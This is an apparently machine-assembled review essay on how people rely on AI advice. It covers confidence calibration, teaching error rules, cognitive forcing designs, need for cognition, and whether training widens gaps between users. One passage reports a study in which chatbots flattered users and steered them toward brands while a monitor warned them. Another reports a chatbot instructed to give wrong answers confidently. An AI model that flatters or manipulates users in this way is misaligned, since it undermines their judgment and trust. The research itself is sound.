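| Bet | staked up to 10 coins on each answer, with coins worth half a cent each | better accuracy, no significant change in calibration |
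| Feedback | judged 20 extra cases, learning after each whether they were right and whether their confidence matched, then saw a summary | better accuracy and calibration, but took more time |

People who received no correction were the worst calibrated, but they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the "think the opposite" and feedback groups rated theirs. Asking users whether they are overconfident is therefore unlikely to identify those who need help.

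Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their third experiment. Of 117 participants, 57 went through the feedback session and the others saw only a few demonstration cases. Everyone then judged 20 cases with an AI that showed its confidence. Feedback improved calibration and reduced under-reliance, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. People who received it also sided more often with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI.

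Feedback also made people better at the task. Their first answers were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and were more accurate than those of the group without feedback. The drop in under-reliance may therefore be partly due to practice on 20 cases with the answers shown. The groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where the person first disagreed with the AI.

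The most important result for error regions comes from cases where the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. There, people who had received feedback made more errors than people who had not, because they had learned to trust the more confident party, which was often wrong in these cases.

Participants saw only one confident wrong answer in the 20 cases. The AI was right on nine of the ten cases where its confidence was high and on six of the ten where it was low. Its confidence was therefore misleading in seven cases, but in six of these it had low confidence in a correct answer.

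An AI may often be confidently wrong in an error region. Suppose the insurer's system recommends investigating burst pipes in rented flats with 90% confidence, although it is right on only 40% of such claims. Marta's confidence is very well calibrated, and she is 75% sure that the claim is sound. If she sides with whichever of them is more confident, she will follow the system. To do better, she needs to know that the system's confidence is unreliable on these claims, which she could learn by being taught an error rule. Ma and colleagues suggest dealing with misleading confidence by teaching people where an AI errs.

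### Pushing confidence up or down

Takayanagi and colleagues propose self-confidence shaping, which moves a person's confidence to whatever level would lead to a better decision, instead of calibrating it. They report that this could improve the performance of people working with AI by nearly 50%.

This figure is a projection from the switching rates given earlier, and it doesn't measure accuracy. Confident people accepted right advice 27.9% of the time and unsure people 41.2%, which is 48% higher. Unsure people accepted wrong advice 43.2% of the time and confident people 20.9%, which is 52% lower. The projection assumes that confident people would behave like unsure people if they became less confident, and vice versa.

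It also assumes that the system lowers confidence only when the AI is right and raises it only when the AI is wrong, but a system that could detect when the AI was right would not need a person to decide. If the system lowered everyone's confidence whether or not the AI was right, the switching rates imply that confident people would accept 13.3 percentage points more right advice and 22.3 percentage points more wrong advice. They would gain overall only if the AI were right in more than about 63% of their disagreements with it (22.3/(13.3 + 22.3)).

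The system could use an error region as a rough guide, trying to raise people's confidence inside the region, where the AI is often wrong, and lower it outside. But an underconfident handler who is told the actual figures for claims inside and outside the region could judge for himself when to rely on the AI, and would know why.

The researchers' proposal to shape readers' confidence by adjusting a text's tone is more troubling. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each company summary with the same facts, and people were more confident after reading the positive or negative version than the neutral one. Adjusting the tone in this way would make readers surer without making them more accurate or giving them better reasons to be sure, and an investor who found out might reasonably stop trusting the summaries.

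They did not test whether the change in tone altered people's use of AI advice. Participants saw the versions at random, so comparing how often they switched after each version would have been a better test of whether confidence causes reliance than comparing people who happened to feel sure or unsure.

### Doubting an answer and doubting oneself

Someone can be sure of one answer while thinking poorly of their ability overall, or the reverse. Researchers call confidence in a single answer local, and confidence in one's ability over a whole task global. Takayanagi and colleagues grouped decisions by local confidence, so their "low-confidence" group includes decisions by generally confident people who were unsure about a hard case.

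In their data, confidence was related to both the person and the case. Simple statistical models predicted whether confidence in a given answer would be above or below the median, where guessing would be right half the time. The models were about 63% accurate using facts about the person, about the same using facts about the case, and about 67% accurate using both. A person's stable traits and the case seem to contribute about equally, although most of what makes people confident remained unexplained.

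When people have been taught a rule about an AI's errors, their confidence about the particular case matters more than their general self-confidence. Owen, a claims handler, needs to know whether he is likely to be right about this burst pipe. His opinion of his own ability as a claims handler is useful only if it helps him judge this.

Global confidence, a person's general view of their ability, can still be an obstacle. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes research by Katyal and colleagues, who found that global confidence shifts with feedback and with confidence in individual answers, but rises less after confident answers in people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Such a person might do well on a run of practice claims, feel sure of each answer, and still think they are bad at claims.

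Cau and Spano also tried to identify people whose confidence was about right. In their first study, 128 people judged 20 cases of the income task without AI and received feedback after each. The researchers called people well calibrated if their average confidence was within five points of their accuracy. By this rule, 116 were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

Twenty questions are too few to classify individuals this finely. If someone is right 60% of the time, their score over 20 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or 11 points. A perfectly calibrated person would therefore score within five points of their true accuracy only about a third of the time. Chance cannot explain why so many more people were overconfident than underconfident, but any one person could easily be mislabeled.

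In the second study, 159 people received the same feedback, plus a summary of their calibration at the end. They then judged 20 new cases without AI, with AI advice after their own first answer, or with AI help that varied with their calibration. People who continued without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Both kinds of AI help raised accuracy compared with no AI, but only advice after a first answer improved calibration. The researchers attribute the gains to people copying the AI's answers and matching its confidence rather than assessing its advice critically.

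This may not conflict with the success of feedback in *Are You Really Sure?*, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ma and colleagues compared people who had received feedback with people who had not. Cau and Spano gave everyone feedback and compared their results during the feedback session with their results afterwards. If people improved early in the session, the baseline would already include that improvement. Cau and Spano's study therefore doesn't show that feedback fails, but it suggests that people can become better calibrated after working with an AI by adopting its confidence. In an error region, a confident system would then make people sure of wrong answers.

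### The novice who defers to a weak AI

The underconfident novice in the worked example believed that the AI was weak in the region but trusted himself even less. No study described here has measured people's confidence, taught them an error rule and then tested whether the less confident ones kept deferring to the AI.

The nearest evidence again comes from the share-price experiment, where people who doubted their own answer often followed an AI they had been told was barely better than a coin toss. This was not necessarily a mistake, since someone who is only guessing does no worse by following the AI. People were also told only the AI's overall accuracy, not that it failed on any particular kind of company.

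In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, a short lesson on machine learning reduced over-reliance among high performers but left the reliance of low performers unchanged. The low performers may have been unsure of themselves or unable to use the lesson, or they may have been right to keep following the AI.

Whether deferring is reasonable depends partly on how many options there are. With two options, it never makes sense to follow an AI that is right 40% of the time, because a coin toss would be right 50% of the time and doing the opposite of its advice would be right 60% of the time. A novice who defers in that situation has misunderstood the rule or has not noticed that it applies.

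With more options, a novice may be right to defer, and he may also be unsure whether a claim is in the error region. Let q be the probability he gives to its being there. The insurer's system is right on 40% of claims in the region and 90% of other claims, so he should expect it to be right with probability 0.4q + 0.9(1 − q), or 0.9 − 0.5q. He should overrule it only if his own accuracy, p, is higher, that is, if q is greater than (0.9 − p)/0.5.

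| Handler's own accuracy | How sure they should be that the claim is in the region before overruling |
|---|---|
| 75% | more than 30% |
| 60% | more than 60% |
| 50% | more than 80% |
| 30% | no degree of certainty is enough |

A skilled handler should overrule the system even when they only suspect that the rule applies, while a novice who is right half the time should do so only when nearly certain. Suppose Owen, who is right half the time, is 70% sure that a leak from the flat upstairs counts as water damage. The system then has a 55% chance of being right, so he should follow it. An observer might attribute his decision to low confidence, even though he used the rule correctly.

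Low self-confidence is therefore a problem only when it is mistaken, and it is unclear how often this happens. Only one of the 128 people in Cau and Spano's first study was underconfident, but between 60 and 80 of the 249 people in the logic study underestimated their scores, and participants in the abstention experiment who did not see themselves as financial experts seemed underconfident on average. These studies used different measures and tasks. The income question was hard for most people, who got only 61% right when choosing between two options, and people may not lower their confidence enough when a task is hard. A trainer who assumes that novices are underconfident and encourages them all to trust themselves could easily make many of them worse.

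### Before, after or instead?

Correcting self-confidence could replace error training for people like the overconfident expert in the worked example, whose losses all came from ordinary claims. Correction alone is risky for anyone whose mistakes fall inside the region, because Ma and colleagues found that it led to more errors when the AI's confidence was misleading.

Ma and colleagues recommend testing people's confidence, and correcting it if necessary, before they start work with an AI. In error training, this helps the trainer learn who is overconfident before deciding what to teach. But the correction might not last. The lesson can lower people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI, and working with the AI can change their self-confidence again if they start to copy the AI's confidence.

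Correcting confidence only after the lesson would catch these changes, but people would have learned the rule without knowing whether they could do better than the AI, and some would have started to ignore its advice when they shouldn't. He and colleagues share this concern and recommend tutorials that show the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI.

Combining the two is probably better. Handlers would first judge practice claims alone, some inside the region and some outside, and rate their confidence in each judgment. The trainer would then teach the rule and show each handler their own score and the system's score for each kind of claim. A few more claims after the lesson would show whether the handler's confidence had shifted. No experiment has compared this plan with teaching the rule first or correcting confidence first, so the support for it comes from the comparison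 of beliefs and the faults of the alternatives.

The number of practice claims limits how well this can work. On 20 claims from the region, a handler who is right 75% of the time will almost certainly see that she beats the system's 40%. A handler who is right 50% of the time will score below 40% about 13% of the time and wrongly learn to defer. Reducing the standard error of his score to five points would take about 100 claims. Deferring on all the region's claims would lower his overall accuracy by only two points, though, because they are a fifth of all claims and he is only 10 points better than the system on them.

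## Do people who enjoy effortful thinking gain more from help in spotting AI errors?

The half-checking novice already judges herself and the system accurately, so correcting her self-confidence would not help. She often fails to notice that a claim falls in the system's error region, and her need for cognition might predict whether she checks.

Suppose the insurer tries to help by making every handler enter an answer before the system shows its own. It isn't obvious who should gain more. People who enjoy thinking might have weighed the claim anyway, in which case the extra step mostly helps those who wouldn't have. But a handler who dislikes effort can enter the first answer that occurs to him and then accept the system's advice as before, so perhaps only people who enjoy thinking will use the extra step to think.

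Researchers have tested forced pauses, explanations, pay and feedback on people with high and low need for cognition. None of these experiments taught participants a rule for when the AI errs, so the findings concern AI advice in general.

### Three ways to make people think about a meal

The main evidence that people high in need for cognition gain more comes from the meal study by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants had to pick the ingredient richest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list. Someone guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

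When the simulated AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in the photograph and recommended replacing the one with the second most, which was already low in carbohydrates. Its explanations always listed four replacements, with estimates of how many carbohydrates each would save and how similar it would taste.

Participants answered 12 questions under each of two designs, which the researchers picked at random from a larger set. The results cover six designs:

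| Design | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| no AI | only the photograph and the lists |
| explanation | the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away |
| uncertainty | the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| on demand (forcing) | a button that revealed the suggestion and explanation |
| update (forcing) | the suggestion and explanation only after giving an answer, which they could then change |
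| wait (forcing) | a message that the AI was processing the image, for 30 seconds, then the suggestion and explanation |

The forcing designs helped people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people using them found the richest ingredient 27% of the time, 19 percentage points more than with the two simple designs (explanation and uncertainty). This gain made up for a little under half of the drop the bad advice caused.

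Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. Across all 12 questions, 33% of answers were fully correct with forcing and 35% with the simple designs. Since forcing helped on the three questions where the AI was wrong, it probably hurt on the other nine. The published averages imply that about 41% of answers to those nine were fully correct with forcing, compared with 46% with the simple designs.

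### What the upper half gained

After the first block of questions, participants rated themselves on four statements from the need for cognition scale. The timing is a weakness, because someone who has just struggled through 13 questions (including one for practice) may feel less fond of hard problems. The researchers then split the sample at the median to see whether forcing widened the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. These are the results for the questions where the AI was wrong:

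| What participants did | Upper half, simple designs | Upper half, forcing | Lower half, simple designs | Lower half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the richest ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Found it and chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Took out the ingredient the AI suggested | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Took out some other wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

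Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing helps people high in need for cognition more than people low in it, although they did not test the difference between the two groups.

The upper half gained 6 points more than the lower half in fully correct answers. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, puts that gap at about 1.5 times its standard error. If the two halves responded alike, chance would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time. For finding the richest ingredient, the gains were 21 and 17 points, a difference of 4 with a standard error of about 8. The calculation treats the four averages as independent, although some people used both kinds of design. However, the paper's test statistics imply almost the same standard errors.

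Finding the richest ingredient is also the better measure of catching the AI's mistake, because the AI got that ingredient wrong. People who found it still had to choose a replacement without help from the AI, whose list was for a different ingredient. With forcing, people in the upper half who found the right ingredient chose the best replacement 38% of the time (11 out of 29), compared with 23% in the lower half (6 out of 26). If the lower half had matched that 38%, about 10% of its answers would have been fully correct, nearly the same as the upper half's 11%. So the two halves seem to have gained about equally in spotting errors, but differed in how well they then chose a replacement.

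Those percentages are based on few answers. If the five AI designs appeared equally often, the upper half gave about two dozen fully correct answers to these questions with forcing, and the lower half gave about one dozen.

The largest difference between the halves went against people who enjoy effortful thinking. With the simple designs, in which the AI explained its mistakes plausibly, they took its wrong suggestions 27 points more often than the other half did. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence about who gained from forcing.

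The lower half was not more alert, though. When its members ignored the AI, they mostly chose another wrong ingredient, and they found the right one no more often than the upper half did. Some may not have been trying. The researchers excluded 49 online workers who picked ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of questions, so anyone who did this half the time stayed in. A careless worker might also give middling ratings on the questionnaire and land in the lower half, and workers who didn't read the AI's suggestions couldn't over-rely on them.

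Neither half became more accurate overall. Fully correct answers went from 44% to 43% in the upper half and from 25% to 21% in the lower half, and neither change was significant. The upper half also liked the forcing designs less. Its average trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, while the lower half's stayed at 3.93. (These too are separate tests, and the difference between the two changes is only about 1.3 times its standard error.)

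### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compare need for cognition with other traits in a larger and newer set of experiments. They gave people seven questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question on the original test, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

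Participants could ask a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for help with each question. They didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to give either the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, chosen at random, and to explain it confidently.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants asked the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they asked, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People with no chatbot answered 46% of the questions correctly. People with a chatbot answered 71% correctly when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

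The researchers use the term "cognitive surrender" for the habit of adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments record people's answers but not how closely they scrutinised the AI's, so someone who read the chatbot's reasoning carefully and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied its answer. In the meal study, people who enjoy thinking accepted wrong suggestions that came with reasons more often than other people did.

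To see who resisted, Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition with five items and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems) with a two-minute test. The table gives odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio is how many times as high those odds are for someone who scores one standard deviation higher on the trait, so a value of 1 means that the trait makes no difference.

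| Outcome | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot (first experiment) | 0.65 | 0.70 (not significant) |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was set to be wrong (first experiment) | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Adopted the chatbot's answer after asking (first experiment) | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.23 (for wrong answers) |
| Gap in accuracy between a right and a wrong chatbot (all experiments) | 0.83 | 0.69 |
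| Followed a wrong answer instead of rejecting it and solving the question (all experiments) | 0.46 | 0.37 |

In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong, and the clearest reason is that they asked it less often. There is only weak evidence that they were more sceptical of its answers once they had asked. In the second experiment, with 485 people, need for cognition was again not significantly related to following the chatbot's answers.

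People can avoid bad advice without detecting any errors if they don't ask for advice. In the second experiment, when people had unlimited time, those who asked the chatbot no more than once got 51.5% of questions right. Those who asked more often got 80.0% right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of 50.2%. The two groups did about equally well because the chatbot was wrong half the time. If it had been right four times in five and people had used it in the same way, the frequent users would have scored about 68%. Like the tutors who discounted all advice, people who rarely ask an AI can seem discerning where it is often wrong, but they lose accuracy elsewhere.

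Those who asked more than once also had lower need for cognition, averaging 3.36 on a five-point scale against 3.57 for the others. Shaw and Nave report a t-statistic of 6.18 for this difference, but the test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, which is possible with 485 people only if it counts each person once for every question. With each person counted once, the statistic would be about 2.5, which is still significant but much weaker.

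The researchers then pooled the data from all 1,372 people. The odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, as they would be if, for example, people answered correctly 80% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The odds ratio of 0.83 means that this 16 would fall to about 13 (roughly 78% against 22%) for someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition. Trust in AI mattered much more, since the figure would rise to about 45 (roughly 87% against 13%) for someone one standard deviation more trusting.

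The pooled data do not show who gains from help, because nearly everyone in them had a chatbot but no help spotting its errors. The third experiment, with 450 people, did offer help. A randomly chosen group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. Shaw and Nave do not report in the main text whether pay and feedback did more for people high in need for cognition, which would have been the most useful test here.

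The chatbot's wrong answer was also always the obvious one, so people could have learned to check its answer whenever it matched their first thought. The researchers did not teach this rule, which would have been a good one, though some people who received feedback may have worked it out.

### Enjoying thought and being good at it

The meal study cannot show whether enjoyment of thinking or skill at the task made the difference. Shaw and Nave offer a way to separate the two because they also measured fluid intelligence. In their first experiment, the correlations between the traits they measured ranged from −0.19 to 0.18, so enjoyment of thinking was at most weakly related to scores on reasoning tests.

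The overlap may still matter, because the effect of need for cognition is small. The researchers do not say whether they estimated the two traits' effects together. If they estimated each separately and the traits correlate at 0.18, the most their data allow, then by a rough calculation, accounting for fluid intelligence would move the odds ratio for need for cognition from 0.83 to about 0.88, which is no longer significantly different from 1. A lower correlation would change the estimate less.

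The odds ratio of 0.46 would hold up better, since the same adjustment moves it only to about 0.54, which is still significant. But it compares people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the question themselves. It leaves out the 7% of cases in which people rejected the wrong answer and gave another wrong one. The odds ratio therefore reflects both people's willingness to overrule an AI and their ability to answer correctly themselves.

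Fluid intelligence is also not the same as skill at the task. Someone who has seen trick questions before may know to distrust the obvious answer, and a general reasoning test would only partly measure this. In the later two experiments, each participant answered one question without the chatbot, but a single question is a very weak measure of skill.

The Cognitive Reflection Test is an awkward choice for separating these things. Psychologists designed it to reward people who stop and reconsider an easy answer, which favors people who enjoy thinking. But in Marta's job, if she doesn't know how water gets into a flat from the floor above, enjoying thinking about it may not be enough for her to judge whether a claim is sound.

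### Do the differences show up elsewhere?

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some worked without AI, and others saw an AI's prediction, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation, such as similar past cases or the changes that would have reversed its decision. People with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or reported mental effort. Both groups said they relied most on the facts about the loan, then on the explanations, and least on the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

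This null result is some evidence against a sizeable difference in accuracy, because the experiment was probably large enough to detect one. If the researchers compared two halves of the roughly 190 people who saw explanations, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The two halves of the meal study differed in overall performance by about 0.8 standard deviations, by a rough conversion of the published test, and a difference that large should have shown up here. But the researchers would have needed many more people to test whether one kind of explanation helps one group more than the other.

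Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition matters less as tasks become more complex. From their review of earlier studies, they also raise the possibility that it matters mainly when users have to do something. In a 2019 study, participants made music playlists and could choose to open explanations. The explanations made those with low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and those with high need for cognition less confident. In a 2020 follow-up where the explanations were always visible, need for cognition made no difference. The puzzle experiments also fit this pattern, since using the chatbot was optional and need for cognition was related to whether people used it.

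Cau and Spano also review a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found no evidence that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on over-reliance in hard mazes. Cau and Spano think the mazes may have been so hard that nearly everyone followed the AI. Another study in their review, Gajos and Mamykina (2022), used a nutrition task in which an AI gave an explanation but no recommendation, so people had to draw their own conclusions. People high in need for cognition learned more about nutrition from this than people low in it. This counts against the idea that differences appear only with forcing designs, though drawing your own conclusions clearly takes some effort too.

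Newer studies of cognitive forcing are hard to interpret. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it, and the researchers had planted a mistake in three of the five plans. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the mistake.

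People who looked for assumptions missed fewer mistakes than people who imagined a step failing, but they did not do significantly better than the control group. Across all the groups, need for cognition was positively but not significantly associated with accurate feedback. The report of these results does not include a test of whether forcing helped people high in the trait more.

Even the direction of the association between enjoying effortful thinking and giving accurate feedback is uncertain, because the statistical model that produced it contradicts the raw results. In the raw results, the group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, but in the model its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. Accuracy was lower on tasks with planted mistakes than on other tasks in the raw results, but higher in the model. A simple explanation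 would be that the model was predicting inaccurate feedback. If so, people who enjoy effortful thinking would have done slightly worse.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that agrees with the meal study. In an experiment with 373 participants on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The paper gives no figures for the two groups, and "particularly" could describe an interaction test or two separate tests of the kind that misled readers of the meal study. The main result is that forcing failed, so there may be no gain to compare between the groups. This is a second-hand summary in one sentence, so it is weak evidence either way.

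### Preferring that someone else decides

Enjoying thinking may matter less than wanting to be the one who decides. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured this preference with a questionnaire about how people make decisions. It covers buckpassing, the tendency to leave decisions to others, with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." It also covers vigilance, the tendency to gather and weigh information carefully before deciding.

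In their experiment, 810 volunteers judged whether statements about food were facts or myths. The researchers asked them to imagine they were preparing a pamphlet for a children's health organisation. For each statement, participants could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. People who scored higher on buckpassing were more likely to ask for the verdict, spent less time on the explanation, and said they relied more on the AI. People who scored higher on vigilance spent longer on the explanations.

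Buckpassing could explain Owen's behavior better than need for cognition does. He might enjoy puzzles and chess and still open an investigation because he would rather leave the decision to the system. A lesson about water damage gives him a reason to doubt the system but doesn't make him more eager to decide for himself.

These are correlations, and participants reported their own reliance; researchers did not observe it. People who spend longer reading an explanation may be checking it or may be letting it persuade them. Mei and colleagues also cite earlier research that links buckpassing to low self-esteem as a decision-maker, so buckpassing overlaps with low self-confidence. If Owen defers because of low self-confidence, evidence of his own accuracy might change that, but it might not if he just dislikes being responsible.

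### From a forced pause to a remembered rule

Forcing designs act at the moment of decision, while trainers teach error rules days or weeks earlier. Applying these studies' findings about forcing to taught rules is therefore an inference.

Buçinca and colleagues describe medical research on diagnostic errors that compares educational strategies, which teach clinicians about common pitfalls, with forcing functions, such as checklists and pauses during diagnosis. The studies they cite suggest that forcing functions improve diagnostic accuracy more, but this comparison doesn't show who benefits. Error-rule training is an educational strategy, so if the result carries over to AI advice, this training may help less than forcing functions on average.

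Need for cognition might make a bigger difference when people are taught a rule about an AI's errors than it does with forcing, because it could affect more steps. It could affect how closely people follow the lesson, whether they remember the rule a week later, whether they ask themselves if a leak from upstairs counts, and whether they work out their own answer. Forcing only helps with the last step. If Owen had to enter an answer before seeing the system's, he would write "pay" and then see "investigate", but nothing on the screen would remind him of what he had learned about rented flats. The nutrition experiment, in which people who enjoy thinking learned more from explanations, points in this direction, although they were learning about food rather than where an AI fails.

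The meal study gives a reason for caution, because enjoyment of thinking did not lead people to check the AI's wrong suggestions when they saw them straight away. This may be because nothing marked any particular suggestion as doubtful, which an error rule would do. If so, people who enjoy thinking could gain the most from a lesson, because they over-relied the most at first and did better at the task once they stopped. But if they followed the AI because its explanations convinced them, a lesson would have to overcome an equally convincing explanation for every claim the rule covers.

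The cost-benefit account of over-reliance suggests that enjoying effortful thinking, which makes checking less of a burden, can change whether someone checks an AI's claims only when the benefit of checking is small. A novice who checks only some claims would gain so little from checking them all that her dislike of the effort could decide whether she does. A well-calibrated expert gains enough to check even if she finds it tedious. If this is correct, need for cognition should make more difference among people who are only slightly better than the AI in its error region than among people who are much better. A researcher who compared people with high and low need for cognition without measuring skill could miss this.

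*AI Watchdog* comes close to comparing a lesson with a prompt at the moment of decision, though it studied manipulation by an AI and not ordinary mistakes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare for a work presentation with chatbots that flattered them, pushed particular brands or steered them in other ways. Some participants got a briefing on these tactics beforehand, and others got a warning when a monitoring program detected one. Each kind of help had two versions, one of which required participants to respond.

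People without any help went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. Only the warning that asked for no response reduced this significantly, to 53.7%. The warning that demanded a response resulted in a rate of 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other two. Neither briefing reduced the rate significantly. With about 30 people in each group, these results don't show that warnings work better than briefings, or that demanding a response weakened the warning. But they also don't support the idea that making people think more helps them more.

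The researchers did not measure need for cognition, but did measure how easily people fall for misinformation. Those who were harder to fool were more likely to flag the chatbot's manipulative messages (a correlation of 0.19), but they followed its recommendations about as often as everyone else (−0.07). With only 150 people, the difference between these correlations is too small to show that the trait affects noticing more than acting. If need for cognition followed the same pattern, people who enjoy thinking would be better at recognising a burst pipe as the kind of claim the system gets wrong, but might still open the investigation.

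## Is it unfair if training helps some users more than others?

People who enjoy effortful thinking did better than others in the meal study. If they also gain the most from a lesson on an AI's errors, the lesson will mostly help people who were already ahead. Public health researchers call this an intervention-generated inequality, a gap that opens or widens because an intervention helps the better-off group more.

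### An idea from public health

The idea grew out of the "inverse care law", which the doctor Julian Tudor Hart proposed in 1971. It holds that the people who most need medical care are the least likely to get it. Later researchers suspected that the same was true of prevention. *What types of interventions generate inequalities?* (Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) looked for evidence in 12 systematic reviews. Media campaigns against smoking and workplace smoking bans tended to widen the gap between richer or better-educated people and the rest. Free folic acid supplements and changes that gave employees more control over their work tended to narrow it. Higher tobacco prices narrowed the gap between income groups but widened the gap between education groups.

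Lorenc and colleagues tentatively conclude that measures that rely on individuals changing their behaviour are more likely to widen gaps than measures that change people's circumstances. Teaching handlers a rule about the AI's errors is the first kind of measure. Repairing the system, or having it label doubtful claims, is closer to the second.

Veinot, Mitchell and Ancker (2018) warned in *Good intentions are not enough* that digital health tools can widen inequality in the same way. According to a later review, *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion*, they locate the problem in access, uptake, adherence and effectiveness. At the insurer, part-time staff might never be invited to the lesson (access) or might skip it (uptake). Owen attended but didn't use the rule (adherence). The weak novice could use the rule faithfully and gain nothing (effectiveness).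 We learn little about access and uptake from laboratory experiments, because the researchers give the lesson to everyone in the training group.

Buçinca and colleagues applied Veinot and colleagues' idea to AI advice. They argued that researchers who audit algorithms for unequal effects should also audit how an interface presents the algorithm's advice, and they checked whether their own forcing designs affected people with high and low need for cognition differently.

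Unequal gains alone don't establish an intervention-generated inequality. Lorenc and colleagues point out that smoking is less common in several British ethnic minorities than among white people, so a programme that reduced smoking more among white people wouldn't count as one. Similarly, Stringham and colleagues saw larger gains among people without graduate computer science training, which would narrow a gap if those people started behind.

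### Two trainings and three standards

Suppose the insurer can afford only one of two trainings. Its handlers fall into two equally large groups that judge equal numbers of claims.

| | Before | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the stronger group | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Accuracy of the weaker group | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 20 points | 5 points |

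A manager who wants the highest average will choose A, while one who wants the smallest gap will choose B. A manager who wants to help the least able first will also choose B, because it leaves the weaker group at 60%, compared with 55% under A.

The best argument for the average is that the mistakes affect people other than the staff. On 10,000 claims, A produces 250 more correct decisions than B. In a hospital or a bank, the decisions would be about patients or loan applicants, and a manager who chose B to be fair to the staff would subject them to more mistakes. If the insurer assigns claims at random, A also gives every claimant a better chance of a correct decision, at least until they learn who is handling their claim.

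This argument weakens if the insurer doesn't assign claims at random. If the weaker group serves the poorer districts, A gives claimants there a 55% chance of a correct decision and claimants elsewhere a 75% chance, so the gap between handlers becomes a gap between claimants. The averages also depend on how many claims each group judges. If the weaker group judged more than two-thirds of them, B would have the higher average.

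The gap matters most to people who compete with each other. Suppose Owen is in the weaker group and the insurer promotes and dismisses people by rank. Training A makes him five points more accurate but doubles the gap between him and his competitors, so he could lose his job even though he has become better at it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, faced a similar problem when they paid participants by rank in an experiment that gave only some of them an AI assistant. Partly for fairness, they ranked people only against others with similar education and the same access to the assistant.

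But a manager who cares only about the gap would have to choose a training C that left both groups at 56% over B, even though both groups would be less accurate than under B and the stronger group would be less accurate than before the training. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

Helping the least able first avoids the objection, because the weaker group does better under B than under C. The strongest argument for it is that the weaker group needs the help more. When the only choices are "pay" and "investigate", a handler who is right half the time does no better than chance, and is probably the most likely to be dismissed. Ten points mean more to that handler than to one who was already at 60%. The choice between A and B depends on how much more, which is open to dispute. If each point gained by the weaker group counts as *w* points, A is worth 15 + 5*w* and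 B is worth 5 + 10*w*, so B is better only if *w* is greater than 2.

Giving absolute priority to the least able users is hard to defend. A rule about where the system errs could not help the weak novice in the earlier example, because he was less accurate than the system even there. To put him first, the insurer would have to drop the lesson and teach him to judge claims instead. When mistakes mainly harm people other than the users, it seems reasonable to start from the average across users, then check whether the weaker users serve particular people and whether any user has got worse.

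### Is disliking effort a ground for complaint?

People who care about gaps in how much training helps different users don't care about every gap. If an insurer found that its training worked better for early risers, it would probably just reschedule the session. Gaps linked to disability or poor schooling are more serious because people generally don't choose these disadvantages, and because they already hold people back in many parts of life, so getting less from training adds to their other losses.

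Need for cognition only partly fits this description. Psychologists regard it as a stable personality trait, and people don't choose their personalities. But someone who dislikes thinking hard about claims may still be able to do it, and employers routinely expect people to do things they don't enjoy.

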